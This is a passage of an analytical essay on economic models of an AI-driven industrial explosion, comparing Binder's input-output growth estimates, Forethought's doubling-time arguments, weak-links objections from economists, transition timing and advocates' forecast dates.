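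That figure comes from a standard economic model in which people choose how much to consume now and how much to invest. The growth rate they choose is (*g* − *ρ*)/*η*, where *ρ* is the rate at which they discount the future and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. The published results fit *ρ* = 0.1 and *η* = 1.5. At emergency utilisation, these values imply reinvesting a little over half. A discount rate of 10% is high, but people might well discount the future that much if they feared war or another catastrophe.

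Competition, however, encourages more reinvestment. If two countries start at the same size and could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will be about twice the size of the second after two years. Binder therefore considers 50% a cautious assumption. This is plausible for rival governments, but less so for companies whose shareholders want dividends.

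Giving up fossil fuels slows growth more than the main table suggests. The table's third row, which is meant to include the cost of a cleaner grid, gives a growth rate of 0.70 a year at emergency utilisation. But the study's separate energy estimates, which use costs projected for 2030, give 0.45 for an economy powered by solar panels with four hours of batteries and 0.50 for a nuclear one. With an average lag of three and a half months, these rates fall to roughly 0.40 and 0.44, or a doubling every 19 to 21 months. An economy that also consumed half its output would take more than three years to double. The solar estimate is still optimistic, because four hours of batteries can't power a grid through the night.

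### Weak points in the tables

The tables record dollars, while growth depends on tonnes, kilowatt-hours and numbers of machines. This isn't a problem by itself. If the price of machines doubled in the two-industry example, several entries would change, but *g* would still be 0.5. Dollar figures become a problem when one industry sells very different products. A dollar spent on semiconductors can buy a motor controller or part of an AI accelerator, and the two depend on very different equipment.

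The capital data are also less detailed than the 398 industries suggest. American statistics give capital needs for only about 70 groups of industries, and Binder assigns each industry the average of its group. A chip fab therefore counts as needing no more equipment per dollar of output than a typical maker of computers and electronics, although equipment makes up most of the cost of a fab. Growth depends mainly on these capital needs, *K*, but only *A*, the table of current inputs, has the full 398-industry detail.

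Coarse data can make growth look too slow as well as too fast. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.71 when Binder uses 71 industries instead of 398, because averaging hides the fast-growing ones. He also ran the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with only 45 industries each, which gave rates of 0.54 for the United States, 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France. Binder sets aside Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose much higher rates he attributes to flawed data. The comparison is good evidence that the result isn't unique to the United States, but it leaves out China, which dominates the supply of robots and magnets.

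A more basic limitation is treating every shortage as a matter of cost, as the mining estimates do. If 1% of the machines in the materials industry take five years to enter service, growth in the two-industry example falls only from 0.50 to 0.48, because producers can order those few machines well in advance. But if the supplier of that 1% can't expand faster than 0.2 a year at any price, the whole economy can grow no faster than 0.2 once existing stocks run out, and doubling takes three and a half years. The input-output tables would look the same in either case. The mirrors in ASML's machines may have a supply limit of the second kind.

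Predictions of fast growth depend most on the assumption of full automation. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which he calls a claim about technology, not economics. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, automation does speed up growth, but "remarkably" slowly, because tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Even when machines do most tasks and improve rapidly, the tasks that people still do, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", hold back output. The two results don't conflict, because Binder assumes that machines do those tasks too. His assumption is less demanding than it might seem, since only work in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing has to be automated, and work such as medicine and law doesn't affect how fast factories multiply.

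The equation gives no probability that this will happen. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, and warns against high confidence. It defines explosive growth as growth of at least 30% in world output within a year, measured from its previous peak. Growth at 30% a year would double output in 2.6 years. Most of Binder's rates are higher, but he measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP.

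Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This is a fair reading. The calculation is a good answer to the objection that factories, mines and power stations need too much machinery to multiply quickly. But it doesn't show whether robots will learn to do the work, and it can't rule out that one scarce input will grow more slowly than everything else.

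### A rougher estimate that agrees

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note by Davidson and Hadshar, also estimates an initial doubling time of about a year. It divides the process into three stages: first AI directs human workers, then robots run factories that make more robots, and finally very small machines build things at great speed.

In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones while AI tells them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double output per worker, that better management could triple it, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again, for roughly ten times today's output in total. This looks much too high, because ten times the output also needs far more machines and materials, and Binder's utilisation figures imply that running every existing plant all week would only roughly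 double output. The management gain is also doubtful, since the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* credits AI with closing only about a third of the gap between average and leading factories, which raises productivity by around 12%.

For the second stage, the note estimates the doubling time in two ways. One divides the capital in American manufacturing by the value the sector adds each year. In 2022 these were $5.4 trillion and $2.6 trillion (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake), which gives about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to cut this by a factor of two to four, and round-the-clock running to outweigh the cost of robot labour, so they settle on a year or less. The two-year figure ignores compounding, which would shorten it to about 17 months, and wear, which would lengthen it again. It also assumes that the mines and power stations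 supplying a factory add as much value per dollar of capital as the factory does, but power stations add much less.

The other method estimates how quickly a robot could earn back the cost of building it. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000, enough to cover a price of $100,000 in five months. But today's price spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years. If robots had to build new factories every year, that part of the cost would be ten times as high, and rushing construction would add more. The paper therefore raises the estimate to one to two years, then halves it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. The paper rightly gives this method less weight. At half human speed, the top of UBTech's current range,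 the same robot would earn $60,000 a year and take 20 months to cover its price, even without the added cost of new factories.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar thank him and a colleague for suggesting the first method. Their appendix ends more cautiously than the main text, with initial doubling times "on the order of a few years". They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each had periods of doubling about every two years, which is probably the best guide to fast growth while people are still involved.

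### Arguments that growth would accelerate

Growth beyond the first doublings is more speculative. The mildest proposal is to produce the same goods in different ways, using existing technology. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that this would raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, with doubling times of four to eight months.

The most convincing change is to stop building things that only people need. A mine without workers needs no offices, canteens, payroll department or truck cabs. Removing these raises growth to 0.88 a year, from 0.68 in a version of the model that gives each industry its own construction lag. Those lags are optimistic because they include no time for permits and assume that every builder matches the fastest construction demonstrated so far.

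Factories could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Durable machines make sense when investors want a return of 5% a year. But if the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, and the machine would be a negligible part of the total for almost all of that time. How much designers could save is uncertain. The study's limits for each type of equipment are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements. Combining these changes with better management and a shift towards more labour per machine gives 1.28 to 1.41 a year.

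Binder repeated the calculation with American tables going back to 1947 and found that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. Companies spent those decades replacing workers with machines, so each unit of output now needs more capital. If robots did the work cheaply, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and far more equipment. When the model uses the best method from any of five years for each of 97 comparable products, and includes most of the other changes, growth reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a year. The result is least reliable for products that have changed a lot, since a machine tool from 1987 may not do the job of one from 2017.

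Davidson and Hadshar instead rely on learning curves, which describe how costs fall as producers gain experience. If robots cost half as much to make, the same economy could make them twice as fast. Across the whole economy, costs have historically halved after 3 doublings of production. Chemicals took 1 to 10 doublings, while computer chips, which improved unusually fast, took only 0.2. They expect robots to take 1 to 5.

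If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. Output is then 512 times as large after five and a quarter years. If the pattern continued, output would become infinite after six years, so it must break down at some point. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* makes the same point about feedback loops in AI and adds that progress could slow long before it reaches physical limits. Learning curves are also based on decades in which researchers had time to study each generation of a product before designing the next. Nobody knows whether the curves would hold if a generation lasted a few weeks.

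### Physical ceilings

Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, so Davidson and Hadshar expect the third stage to involve tiny machines. Bacteria can double in hours, but are probably too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days under ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that doubling in days or weeks is a reasonable upper limit on speed. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible. But they grow from food that other organisms have already made, and they don't make industrial materials such as steel, so they are poor evidence that engineers could build machines that double as fast and also produce everything an economy needs.

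One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* proposed a less exotic version, an ordinary machine shop shrunk to a fifth of its size in every dimension. Many industrial processes would then run about five times as fast, and the reader roughly estimated a doubling time of five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up in this way, as the reader acknowledged, and a miniature shop would eventually have to build full-size machines to be of much use.

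Energy sets a firmer limit on how fast production could grow. Commenters on a forum copy of *The Industrial Explosion* debated how long a solar panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. If that takes a year, an economy that used all its solar power to make new panels could double no faster than about every eight months. Another commenter replied that this limit applies only to present technology, because duckweed, a small floating plant that also runs on sunlight, doubles much faster.

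The total supply of sunlight is a firmer limit. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or 10¹⁶ watts. At 100 watts each, about what a human body uses, that is enough to run 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as companies have made so far. They then extend their learning curves over that billionfold increase. The doubling time falls to a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on moderate ones and less than a second on aggressive ones. The last figure is so implausible that it suggests such an extrapolation deserves little trust.

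Even the cautious figure is probably too fast, because it counts only robots, which start from almost nothing. The smelters, factories and power stations they depend on already exist on a large scale, so they have less room to multiply. People already use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so the whole economy's energy use could double only about nine times before reaching 10¹⁶ watts. If costs halve with every three doublings, nine doublings would cut the doubling time from a year to about six weeks, similar to that of a rat population. If costs halve with every five, the doubling time would fall only to about three and a half months. Better energy efficiency would leave room for more doublings. Fusion power could add energy without using sunlight, but 10¹⁶ watts of extra heat is about 20 watts for every square metre of the planet, several times the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have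 added to the air.

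## The transition from today's economy and the work that stays human

Binder's maximum growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and the American economy is far from that mix. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, as Binder notes, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Robots could run every hotel, hospital and shop in the country without adding to the supply of machine tools. An automated economy would first have to build many more machine shops, steelworks and power stations, starting with the few it has.

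### Growing from a small start

Suppose that investors set up a separate automated sector, in which machines do all the work and the owners reinvest everything. Its capital *C* grows at rate *g*. The ordinary economy, with a yearly output (GDP) of *Y*, also puts a share *s* of that output into the new sector each year, so

d*C*/d*t* = *gC* + *sY*

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after *t* years is

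*C*(*t*) = (*sY*/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the ordinary one. If each dollar of yearly output takes *k* dollars of capital, that happens when *C* = *kY*, or after

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *kg*/*s*)

The table uses *k* = 3, an illustrative value. The two higher growth rates are Binder's for today's utilisation and for an emergency.

| Share of GDP invested | *g* = 0.30 | *g* = 0.56 | *g* = 0.79 |
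|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 1% | 15.0 years | 9.2 years | 6.9 years |
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 13.3 years | 9.8 years |

At *g* = 0.56, investing 130 times less money makes the wait less than three times as long. The share *s* appears only inside the logarithm, so each tenfold cut in it adds about 2.3/*g* years, or roughly four years in the middle column. The growth rate matters much more because it determines how fast everything already built multiplies. Binder's version of this calculation gives about five years at 13% of GDP and twelve at 0.1%. He treats 13% as a rough ceiling because that is what Americans now invest in physical capital, including houses.

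The weakness of this model is that, in it, investors can buy whatever machines they need. A country that spends 13% of GDP on houses, offices and equipment can't suddenly spend it all on machine tools, because manufacturers don't have the capacity to make that many. The model is better evidence that a few determined investors could start the process than it is a guide to when output would double.

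### Why electricity takes longest

Binder's fuller model deals with this problem by dividing the American economy into 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its existing capacity allows, and the planner can invest only the output left after current inputs, replacement and consumption. Binder holds consumption and net exports at today's levels and keeps today's production methods, except that machines do the work.

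According to the turnpike theorem, the best plan for a distant goal is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries, keep that mix for most of the period, and switch to the desired product near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long trip may go out of the way to reach a motorway. The plan is therefore largely the same whether the planner ultimately wants electricity or shoes.

In this model, machinery and metals double within months because today's economy makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth needs. Utilities, mostly electricity, grow the slowest of the important industries. Power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar they earn, and the industry is already large, so the planner has little spare capacity to redirect. Binder uses electricity as his best single measure of the size of the economy because everything else needs it.

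| Time for electricity output to double | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's utilisation | 4.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Binder's labour costs, today's utilisation | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Binder's labour costs, emergency utilisation | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |

By the third doubling, the economy is growing almost as fast as it can. The number of robots does not limit growth, since the emergency case has more than 20 million of them by about the fourth year.

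These times assume that new plant starts producing as soon as someone pays for it. The next table adds construction lags and limits on the share of output that the economy saves, with every case at emergency utilisation.

| Share of output saved | Years to double and to quadruple, no lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 and 4.5 | 4.3 and 6.6 | 5.8 and 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8 and 6.6 | 5.3 and 8.5 | 6.7 and over 10 |

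With a half-year lag and 50% saving, electricity output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Saving more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Scrapping old buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most. Americans own roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most of the surplus is housing, shops and hospitals, which are in use and would work poorly as factories.

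The planner foresees everything and never waits for a permit or a transformer, so real companies would probably take longer. Binder points out that businesses will have spent years shifting towards robots and capital goods by the time full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition. All of these figures count years from full automation, not from today, and the count wouldn't begin when robots could do only nine-tenths of the work.

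### If one task in twenty stays human

Binder argues that falling slightly short of full automation wouldn't matter much. If people still have to do one task in 20, robots free the workers who did the other 19. Those workers can move to the remaining task, so output can grow twentyfold before it needs more people. Binder expects that engineers will probably have automated the last tasks by then. In his emergency case without lags, electricity output would take a little over six years to grow twentyfold, so the engineers would have roughly that long.

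The arithmetic is right if every freed worker can do the remaining work. If only a share *m* of them can, and production needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output can grow by a factor of at most 1 + 19*m*. That limit is 10.5 if half the freed workers can switch and 2.9 if a tenth can. If none can, output doesn't grow.

A low value of *m* is quite plausible, because the last tasks left to people are unlikely to be easy to learn. Finding out why a batch of chips has failed, for example, takes years of experience. If each expert can train one newcomer every two years, the number of experts doubles every two years and takes almost nine years to grow twentyfold. If training takes four years, twentyfold growth takes more than 17. The economy would still grow quickly by today's standards, but only as fast as new experts could be trained.

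Distance is another obstacle. A cashier who loses a job in Ohio cannot take one polishing lithography mirrors in Germany, even with the right training, unless Germany grants a visa and the cashier is willing to move.

One task in 20 is also an average. If people still do half the tasks in making those mirrors, the mirror maker's current staff can only double its output. To increase output twentyfold, it would need ten times its current staff. The extra workers would have to come from other industries, and until they arrived, the shortage would hold up every fab that needs the mirrors.

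Binder could reply that the pool of workers is larger than his argument assumes. Mining, construction, energy and manufacturing employ well under a quarter of American workers, so people in other jobs could move into these industries if machines took over their current work. AI could also make newcomers useful sooner. In the first phase of Forethought's scenario, AI directs human workers before robots replace them. This would help with tasks that machines can't do because they lack manual skill, since AI could supply the knowledge while a person did the physical work, but it would help much less with tasks that need judgement AI lacks.

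Production can also adapt by using more of what is cheap. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives formulas that allow for this. Let *f* be the share of tasks that people still do, and *σ* the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If machines do their tasks in unlimited quantity, output can rise by a factor of

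(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)) if workers can move freely between tasks, or

(1/*f*)^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) if they can't move at all.

With *f* at one in 20, the limits are as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution *σ* | Workers move freely | Workers can't move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 20 times | No growth |
| 1/6 | 36 times | 1.8 times |
| 1/3 | 89 times | 4.5 times |
| 1/2 | 400 times | 20 times |

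Binder's twentyfold figure is therefore on the low side if workers can move. If they can't, it is on the high side unless tasks substitute for one another fairly well. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the American economy, which would support Binder's figure. But those estimates cover the whole economy, where companies have many ways to adjust. The elasticity is probably close to zero for a mirror that only one company can make.

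### The economists' case for slower growth

Economists who expect slower growth use much the same arithmetic. If *σ* is 1/2 and workers stay where they are, output rises by a factor of 1/*f*. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so an infinite amount of free software would raise output by only about 2%. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. Automating half of all tasks would double output, while automating 90% would raise it tenfold and automating 95% would raise it twentyfold.

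Charles Jones, one of the two economists who developed the weak-links model, gives the example that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains will take longer to arrive. He still considers it distinctly possible that growth will speed up.

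For historical evidence, Jones and Christopher Tonetti calculate what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while their existing machines kept improving at the actual rate. They find that 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. This supports both sides, because it shows that much of the growth comes from giving machines new tasks, which Binder's argument depends on, and little from improving machines that stay on the old ones.

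*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that the tasks companies automate next will, on average, be those with the highest labour costs. That is reasonable unless expensive tasks are also the hardest for machines, in which case the weak links will last longer than the model implies.

Even the fastest of their main scenarios reaches growth of only 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones. At that rate, output would double in under six years, which is slow by Binder's standards but extraordinary by ordinary ones. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. So part of this dispute is about when machines will be able to do the work, and growth models can't settle that.

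Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, made the best-known low estimate, that AI will add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the saving on each. If AI cuts costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, for instance, productivity rises by about 0.75%. Binder objects that Acemoglu gets such a small number by essentially freezing AI at its 2023 abilities for a decade. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, given how much AI has improved since. But Binder is asking what happens after machines can do everything, which the estimate doesn't address, so Acemoglu could be right about the decade even if Binder is right about what follows full automation.

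### Conditions for faster growth

Other economists ask what full automation would do. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this kind and finds that the central condition is whether capital can become a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself. At present it can't, because a company that buys more machines without hiring anyone soon runs out of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less.

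In the simplest case, machines can do everything a worker can, and growth depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. Output grows exponentially if that number stays fixed, and if it rises, the growth rate rises too. Both results require people to save a reasonable share of their income and machines to copy themselves reasonably quickly.

Rapid growth can begin before every task is automated, as long as engineers keep finding ways to automate tasks faster than companies can build the machines. Each new machine can then take over work that a person still does, so it is worth as much as an extra worker. This helps Binder's case, but only until companies have enough machines for every task that machines can do. After that, the remaining human tasks limit growth again.

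Trammell and Korinek also consider the case where one input can't grow. In their main version, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to the fixed input. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income today. With a share of 5%, technology that improves by 1% a year would support growth of 20% a year.

They point out that the fixed input could equally be a skill that machines can't learn. If the people who have it receive a constant 20% of all income, the same 1% of progress supports growth of only 5% a year. But if nothing can substitute for the skill, their share rises towards 100% as machines become plentiful, and growth stalls until someone finds a way to do without it.

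The list of human tasks may also get longer. Trammell and Korinek note that past automation created new occupations, such as web developer, so counting how many of today's tasks AI can do may underestimate how much work remains to be automated. But they argue that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that had all of them could do the new jobs too.

Erdil and Besiroglu's review tests the other side by looking for reasons why automation might fail to bring explosive growth. It covers nine objections:

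- regulation
- inputs that can't expand, such as land
- slow automation
- AI too unreliable to deploy
- research that turns out harder than expected
- misleading statistics
- a preference for human services
- the modest effects of earlier inventions
- physical limits

Erdil and Besiroglu rate five of these possible obstacles as unlikely to block explosive growth and four as very unlikely to. Yet even assuming near-complete automation, they put the chance of explosive growth at only about 50%.

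The two judgements are compatible because small risks add up. If each unlikely objection has a 15% chance of being decisive and each very unlikely one has a 5% chance, and all are independent, the chance that at least one is decisive is 64%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to be related, so if one fails, others probably fail too, which lowers the total. Answering objections one at a time can therefore create too much confidence, though these percentages are only illustrative.

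### Slow adoption

Binder argues that the time companies take to adopt new technology would at worst delay an industrial explosion. Nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years make little difference. He adds that businesses and consumers have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet.

This argument is convincing if automation starts late, but less so if it spreads slowly. If automation raises output twentyfold over 11 years, growth averages more than 30% a year, but if the same increase takes 40 years, it averages less than 8%. The comparison with generative AI is also weak, because anyone with a phone could use a chatbot on the day it came out. Factories have to buy robots, install them and rearrange the work around them. At the growth rate the IFR forecasts, yearly installations of industrial robots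 would take about ten years to double.

Erdil and Besiroglu say general-purpose robotics could plausibly cause a long delay, because physical tasks could need far more data and computing than office work. But they consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition. They also note that steady automation produces uneven growth. If companies automate 1% of all tasks each year and output rises by the factor of 1/*f* used above, output takes 50 years to double the first time. Later, going from 90% of tasks to 95% doubles it in five years.

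The simple model at the start of this section provides another reply to Binder. Even if most companies ignored robots, an automated sector that attracted 1% of GDP would match the ordinary economy in about nine years. However, that sector would need land, grid connections and permits from people who might not want it to grow.

### Who pays and who buys

Private investment is about 18% of America's $29 trillion GDP. Raising it to 50% would take more than $9 trillion extra a year, which people would have to save instead of spending.

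Trammell and Korinek find that saving could rise or fall. Higher returns make saving more attractive but also make people richer, which lets them spend more now. Automation would also shift income from wages to profits, and people who live on profits tend to save more.

The incentive to invest would be strong at first. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise as robot builders outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Underused factories would run harder and might employ more people while the boom lasted. Prices would fall once the new capacity started producing.

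Falling prices create a problem for whoever paid for that capacity. Suppose an investor wants a 10% annual return and a machine loses 10% of its output each year through wear. At steady prices, the machine has to start out earning 20% of its original cost per year. If the price of its output halves every year, the required starting rate rises to 89% (0.10 + 0.10 + ln 2). Its earnings then shrink quickly, so it has to earn back about 62% of its cost in the first year and all of it in under three years, compared with about seven years at steady prices. A robot might earn back its cost that quickly, but power stations usually take a decade or more. Power generation, the slowest industry in Binder's model, could therefore also be the hardest to finance.

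Debt makes this worse. If a company borrows to double its capacity and its prices halve, it sells twice as much for the same revenue and still owes the loan. Owners who reinvest their own profits are better off, because their wealth is in machines, which keep growing in number. Rapid expansion would therefore suit governments and companies with large profits better than companies that depend on bank loans.

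Trammell and Korinek describe a related limit on research. A company that invents a better process earns extra profit only until a rival improves on it. If inventions came fast enough, that period would be too short to recover the cost of the research, and companies would do less of it. This is a stronger objection to predictions of accelerating technology than to Binder's basic result, which only requires companies to copy factories they already know how to build.

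Demand is a smaller problem than it may seem. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for over three doublings. But people who need goods may not be able to pay for them, especially if they have lost their jobs to robots. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall after full automation, depending on how technology develops and how scarce natural resources become. Producers could sell machines to one another for some years without many consumers, but the owners would eventually need a use for the output, such as their own comfort, public spending or weapons.

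### Possible is not the same as likely

Grilo objects that Binder's work provides very little evidence about likelihood, and this objection applies even more to the transition than to the maximum growth rates. The model's planner takes the fastest path by design, but real investors would have to guess which industries would run short, and many would wait to see whether the first robot factories made money. The model doesn't estimate how likely they would be to choose anything like the planner's path.

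Trammell and Korinek don't estimate probabilities either, but they looked for early signs in the data. As of September 2025, growth was not rising, computers' share of investment was not increasing rapidly, and there was little evidence of a self-sustaining boom in the supply chains for robots and computing equipment. They caution that if AI first automates research, there may be almost no warning in economic statistics. The physical expansion should be easier to see coming, because in Binder's model the output of machinery and metals surges years before electricity output doubles.

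## The dates advocates give

Converting Binder's transition times into calendar years requires a forecast of when machines will be able to do all the work, and few advocates offer one. Most of their dates are for one part of the loop, such as a better robot or a bigger factory.

### Claims about the whole loop

Altman suggests that 2027 may bring robots that can do real-world tasks, which is the closest he comes to giving a date for his robot-run supply chain. Taken literally, this suggestion is almost certain to come true, because the Figure 02 robot was already loading parts at BMW in 2025.

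In *Abundant Intelligence*, published in September 2025, Altman sets the more specific aim of building a factory that produces a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He expects this to take years and to need advances in chips, power, construction and robotics. TechRadar covered the post at the time in *Sam Altman’s vision for AI is huge* (2025).

A gigawatt a week is 52 gigawatts a year, or 2.6 times Musk's estimate of the world's current output of AI chips. If that output grew by 30% a year, the rate at which ASML plans to expand EUV capacity in 2027, it would reach 52 gigawatts in just over three and a half years, but OpenAI would need every chip. If OpenAI could get only a quarter of them, it would have to wait about nine years.

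OpenAI's more recent language is cautious. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, writes that the objective is to deploy "the right capacity, at the right time, against credible demand". She neither repeats nor withdraws the goal of a gigawatt a week.

Musk has set a date for Optimus production, but not for his largest goal, making a terawatt of chips a year, mostly for space. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Altman and Musk as saying in July that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, has arrived. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, partly because AI had shown no ability to sustain itself. Self-expanding production would give AI that ability.

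The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI can do the job of the best human coders faster and more cheaply by March 2027. It speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task, follows in December. In a passage copied in Bmann Consulting's *Article*, people realise by 2029 that they are obsolete, and a few niche industries still trade with the robot economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that, as early as 2030, AI could have automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

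That leaves little more than two years between superintelligence and a self-sufficient economy. In Binder's model, doubling electricity output alone usually takes longer than that, but the model excludes new technology, which a superintelligence would presumably invent.

Kokotajlo's team has since moved its dates back. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028, though he still considered 2027 the most likely year. The team's later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, puts superintelligence in 2030 unless governments act, and recommends that the United States and China delay it until 2040. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* gives the scenario's publication date as 9 July 2026. The date for superintelligence without a deliberate delay therefore moved back by two to three years in the 15 months between the two scenarios.

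Even with the recommended delay, economic growth would be "roughly doubling every year" (presumably meaning that output doubles) and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Robots advance more slowly in other scenarios. In *Android Dreams* (2025), whose author draws on experience at Optimus, AI-controlled robots account for half of world GDP by 2045. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, household robots become only as reliable and widely adopted between 2028 and 2030 as Waymo's driverless taxis were in 2025.

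| Kind of claim | Who and when | What happens | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Altman, June 2025 | Robots do real-world tasks | Possibly 2027 | None given |
| Company | Altman, June 2025 | Robots run the supply chain and build more robots, fabs and data centres | No date | People make the first million humanoids |
| Company | Altman, September 2025 | A factory makes a gigawatt of AI infrastructure a week | No date, but "years" | Advances from chips to robotics |
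| Company | Musk, March 2026 | Terafab makes a terawatt of chips a year, mostly for space | No date | About 50 times today's world output |
| Company | Musk, October 2026 | Tesla makes 20,000 Optimus robots a week | About the end of 2027 | A new supply chain and a finished design |
| Scenario | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A robot economy makes people obsolete | 2029 | Superintelligence in December 2027 |
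| Scenario | *Android Dreams*, November 2025 | Robots make up half of world GDP | 2045 | New methods produce general-purpose robot AI |
| Scenario | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Superintelligence | 2030, or 2040 with a delay | The later date needs American and Chinese action |
| Calculation | Forethought, 2025 | Robots double in about a year at first | No start date | Abundant AI able to control robots as well as people control their bodies |
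| Calculation | Binder, August 2026 | Electricity output doubles | Four years after full automation | Machines can do all the work at a competitive cost |

### From full automation to a calendar year

Binder's two example dates for sufficiently capable AI, 2030 and 2050, lead to very different dates for what follows.

| Full automation | Electricity output doubles | It doubles again | Everyone could live like a wealthy American |
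|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2034 | 2036 | About 2040 |
| 2050 | 2054 | 2056 | About 2060 |

In Binder's model, changing the construction lags, savings and utilisation moves the first doubling by about four years, while changing the starting date moves it by twenty. A better growth model would therefore do little to narrow the range of dates. Binder says that today's AI systems are "not close" to doing all human work and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

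The dates in the table also depend on robots being ready as soon as the AI is. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because doing all those jobs requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and an ability to predict how objects behave. If capable robots arrived five years after the AI, every date would be five years later.

### Why physical growth would come second

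In Forethought's account, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI capability to take off first. Their estimate of a one-year doubling time assumes cheap, capable AI is already available to control the robots. Software can also improve faster than industry can grow. A company can train a new AI model in months and copy it onto any suitable computer, while each extra robot needs materials, parts and a factory. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

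Robots would also be too few to raise total output much while people still did most of the work, even if the number of robots doubled every year. AI that directs human workers could raise output sooner because the workers already exist.

The gap in speed might not last. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss a case for physical doubling times of a week. They also argue that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger for industry than for software. Physical growth could therefore start later but continue for longer.

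### If chips or robots hold back AI

This order depends on AI improving quickly with existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a sceptical alternative in which a shortage of computing power slows AI research, while construction times and regulations slow automation. AI would improve a little and automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and the extra chips would improve AI again. The takeoff would last decades, with cognitive and physical growth happening together.

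*AI 2027* replies that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips, as about half of the progress from scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms. But the scenario itself includes a large computing bottleneck. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of an AI system think 50 times as fast as people, equivalent to 15 million people working at normal speed. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because they lack enough computing power for their experiments. A somewhat tighter bottleneck would delay everything after that point. Davidson and his colleagues give the software loop only about even odds of accelerating by itself.

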